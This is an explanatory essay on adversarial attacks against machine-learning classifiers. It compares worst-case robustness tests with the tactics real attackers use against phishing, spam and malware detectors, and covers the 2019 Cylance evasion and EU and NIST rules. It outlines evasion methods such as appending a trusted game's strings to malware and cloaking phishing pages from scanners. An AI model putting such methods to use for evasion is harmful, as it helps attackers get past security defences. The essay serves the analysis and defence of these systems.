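| A payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still works |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

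Pirates crop illegal streams heavily or add wide borders, and viewers tolerate this because they want to see the match. Researchers often justify studying small changes with the example of a stop sign altered to mislead a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. They let the attacker change the background by any amount but not the digit or the pixels next to it. A person could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, which drew randomly placed lines across the image, required no knowledge of the classifier and found an error after a median of six queries.

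An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter an image. They can try unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defence that raises the error rate on such images makes this easier.

Gilmer and colleagues exempt some research on spam, malware and intrusion detection from this criticism, including a spam study that limited the number of changes an attacker could make but gave a realistic reason for the limit. However, they object to defences that assume malware authors will change only a few of the features the detector uses. The transplantation attacks on Android detectors later supported that objection.

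### What a phishing detector met in July 2022

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied the methods attackers actually use. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to compare webpages with the sites of known brands.

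In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the others and released screenshots of 100 pages. The phishers had used simple tactics, such as blurring a logo or adding a background pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques are decades old and still work.

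The way the company selected these pages weakens the evidence about sophisticated attackers. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind. The detector treats a page as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's site but isn't that site, and as harmless if the resemblance is weak. Pages in between remain visible to users and go into a queue for analysts.

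A phisher who pushed the resemblance score low enough would therefore never appear in the queue. The gradient attack on PDF detectors aimed for the lowest possible score. A sample of uncertain pages shows that crude tactics cause trouble, but it would miss many of the most successful attacks, whatever method produced them. A finished page also rarely reveals how its author chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients and say only that nobody can prove it yet.

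A phishing page has to fool its reader as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past a detector, without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing.

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared how easily 470 people recognised altered and ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew that they were looking for phishing. They recognised pages drawn from the 100 real examples more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so counting only what gets past the detector overstates the harm from crude disguises. But three of the four kinds of alteration that the researchers made themselves deceived people about as often as unaltered phishing did, so phishers could evidently do better than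 many of them did in 2022. Only the fourth kind, added typos, was clearly easier to notice.

### Whole systems and the cost of an attack

A deployed classifier is usually one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer may not learn which action triggered it. The search that evaded PDFrate relied on repeated scores, so it would be much harder to run against Facebook's system.

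*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes evaluations of deployed systems with millions of users, to which the researchers had full access. They found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next model had to process data outside the range it could handle. Unsophisticated attacks were more likely than carefully computed ones, and just as hard to stop. However, even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt. The researchers therefore suggest that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. A test of the classifier alone would not measure the benefit of this defense.

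An attacker's effort is also hard to measure by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A phisher in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

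Practitioners seem to agree that computed attacks are a low priority. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues surveyed them about securing their machine learning systems and took the study's title from one reply, "Why do so?" At a research seminar that July, people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues quote one comment that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without telltale marks, rather than the optimisation.

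These opinions are useful evidence about priorities but weaker evidence about attackers, because a company that can't recognise a computed attack will report that it has never seen one. Yuan and colleagues note that recent interview studies depend on practitioners' own understanding of such attacks.

### The case for worst-case tests

The worst-case error $R(B)$ depends on what an attacker can change, not on how the attacker finds the change. Gradients are one way to search, but someone who guesses may eventually arrive at the same file. The search that evaded PDFrate and Hidost used no gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients as one who tries random changes of the same kind and keeps the best. So a weakness that a designer finds with gradients is still a weakness when attackers only guess.

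This argument is strong when the designer has described the attacker's options correctly and attackers can make many attempts. It is weaker when attempts are few, because a change that takes a million guesses to find is little use to an attacker the system blocks after twenty. It does not help when $B$ leaves out what attackers actually do, as the background attack on handwritten digits showed.

Defenders of worst-case tests also argue that attackers use simple methods today because these are enough to beat present defences. Phishers blur logos because blurring works. If detectors learn to recognise blurred logos, phishers will try something else, just as spammers moved their text into images once filters could detect spam by its words. Athalye and colleagues therefore require a defence to withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet.

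That is a good reason to test beyond the attacks already seen, especially for products that are slow to update. It doesn't show that attackers will turn to small, computed changes next, since they may have many other easy options. A defence against current attackers can also be worth having. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter designed to resist the deliberate misspellings common at the time, although it still failed in the worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

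The remaining argument is that a classifier must be robust to small changes to be robust to larger ones. Giving an attacker more options never lowers the worst-case error, so a classifier that fails a test with small changes is also vulnerable to a real attacker who can make those changes. Someone who alters a road sign that a camera will see from a distance often can't make them.

Passing the small-change test is much weaker evidence. The defence for handwritten digits held up against changes within its budget but failed completely when the background was changed. According to Gilmer and colleagues, some of the researchers who introduced the small-change problem intended it as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to others. By 2018, the best solutions did not seem to have carried over.

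### How often attackers have to be present

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. Ian Goodfellow, who disagreed with his co-authors on parts of the 2018 paper, argued that designers should choose between accuracy and robustness by approximating the conditions of deployment. Attackers will probably be present some of the time, but not always.

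Let $a$ be a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs and $r$ its accuracy under attack, with subscripts $d$ for a defended classifier and $u$ for an undefended one. If all errors cost the same, the defended classifier makes fewer errors when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{a_u - a_d}{(a_u - a_d) + (r_d - r_u)}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example from other work in which a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The CIFAR-10 figures given earlier allow a similar calculation. The ordinary network has 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% under one. The 2018 adversarial training model has 87.14% accuracy without an attack and 44.04% under one, so it does better than the ordinary network if more than 14.8% of images come from attackers. For the best entry in April 2026, with 93.68% accuracy without an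 attack and 73.71% under one, that threshold falls to 1.5%, although this network is also much larger than the ordinary one.

Protecting against small changes therefore sacrifices less accuracy than it used to. But both percentages hold only if every attacker makes small changes. If attackers instead use a method that fools both networks equally often, $r_d - r_u$ is zero and $\pi^*$ is 100%, so the defence never gives a net benefit.

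### The Cylance evasion of 2019

In July 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that they could get malware past Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network. They had reverse-engineered the product and found that it strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. SC Media reports that Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers added text strings from the game to the end of malicious files, and the malware still worked.

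The evasion worked because the detector was designed on the assumption that features typical of a trusted program are evidence that a file is safe. That assumption holds when nobody is trying to deceive the detector, but anyone can copy a trusted program's strings into a malicious file. In the attacker model of Biggio and colleagues, this mistake falls under item (c.iv), which covers the features an attacker can change. The good-word attacks on spam filters that Lowd and Meek had published 14 years earlier exploit the same weakness. A monotone detector would have prevented this evasion.

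Estimates of the method's success rate differed. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, it worked on all of the top 10 malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official vulnerability notice, lists a reported rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance rejected the description "universal bypass". In a statement quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, it said that the flaw affected one type of feature and caused errors "in limited circumstances". Even at 50%, an attacker with two or three different malicious files would probably get at least one past the software.

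Within three days, Cylance released a fix that made the file reader check for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published strings but thought that attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection. It advised developers to keep signatures and other traditional methods alongside machine learning, and to test their products with public toolkits for generating adversarial examples. Those toolkits were built largely for small changes to images, so a developer who didn't adapt them could easily have missed this evasion.

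Both sides of the dispute can cite the case. The attack required no gradients and was far from subtle. But finding it took specialists who studied the product in detail, so an evaluation that assumed attackers of average skill and knowledge would probably have missed it. A worst-case test that allowed the attacker to add any content would have had a good chance of finding it. Once the specialists had found the strings, an unskilled attacker could have used them. None of these reports describes criminals using the method, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how much harm, if any, it caused.

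### Comparing estimates with losses in operation

The most direct check would compare a pre-release estimate with the share of attacks that got through after release. Hardly any published work from 2025 or 2026 makes this comparison. Anthropic's successive tests of its safeguards come close, but they compare one group of recruited attackers with another.

Part of the difficulty is that unnoticed attacks cannot be counted. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed phishing messages that had passed every security layer in place and that recipients at five companies had reported over ten months. If recipients reported half of such messages, 100 reports would mean that 200 got through, but if they reported one in ten, 1,000 did. The miss rate also depends on how many messages the filters blocked.

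Boulila and colleagues had to build their own analysis system to overcome cloaking, in which a site hides its phishing page from automated scanners but shows it to the victim. A simulation that changes only the words or images on a page leaves out this tactic.

Pre-release tests to compare with real attacks are often missing too. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) report that earlier robustness tests of phishing detectors mostly examined individual neural networks, and that none had tested a detector from end to end in a practical setting. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical because outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients or easily query it. Its evidence that real attackers don't use gradient attacks comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it does not add an independent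 observation.

### What official rules ask of designers

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It does not specify what knowledge or budget a simulated attacker should have, or set a minimum accuracy under attack. Technical standards may eventually supply some of this detail.

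The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Most of the classifiers in the preceding sections probably fall outside Article 15. The list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, like the face and fingerprint system tested with fake traits. Under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary intrusion detector should also be excluded.

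The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy covers generative models as well, and classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as Barreno and Biggio and their colleagues did. It is voluntary and gives designers common terms for describing an attacker, but it doesn't specify which attacker to test against or what result counts as a pass. The biometric test standards are more specific about how to count errors. Under the AI Act and the taxonomy, designers still have to choose the attacker, set the budget and decide how much loss is acceptable.
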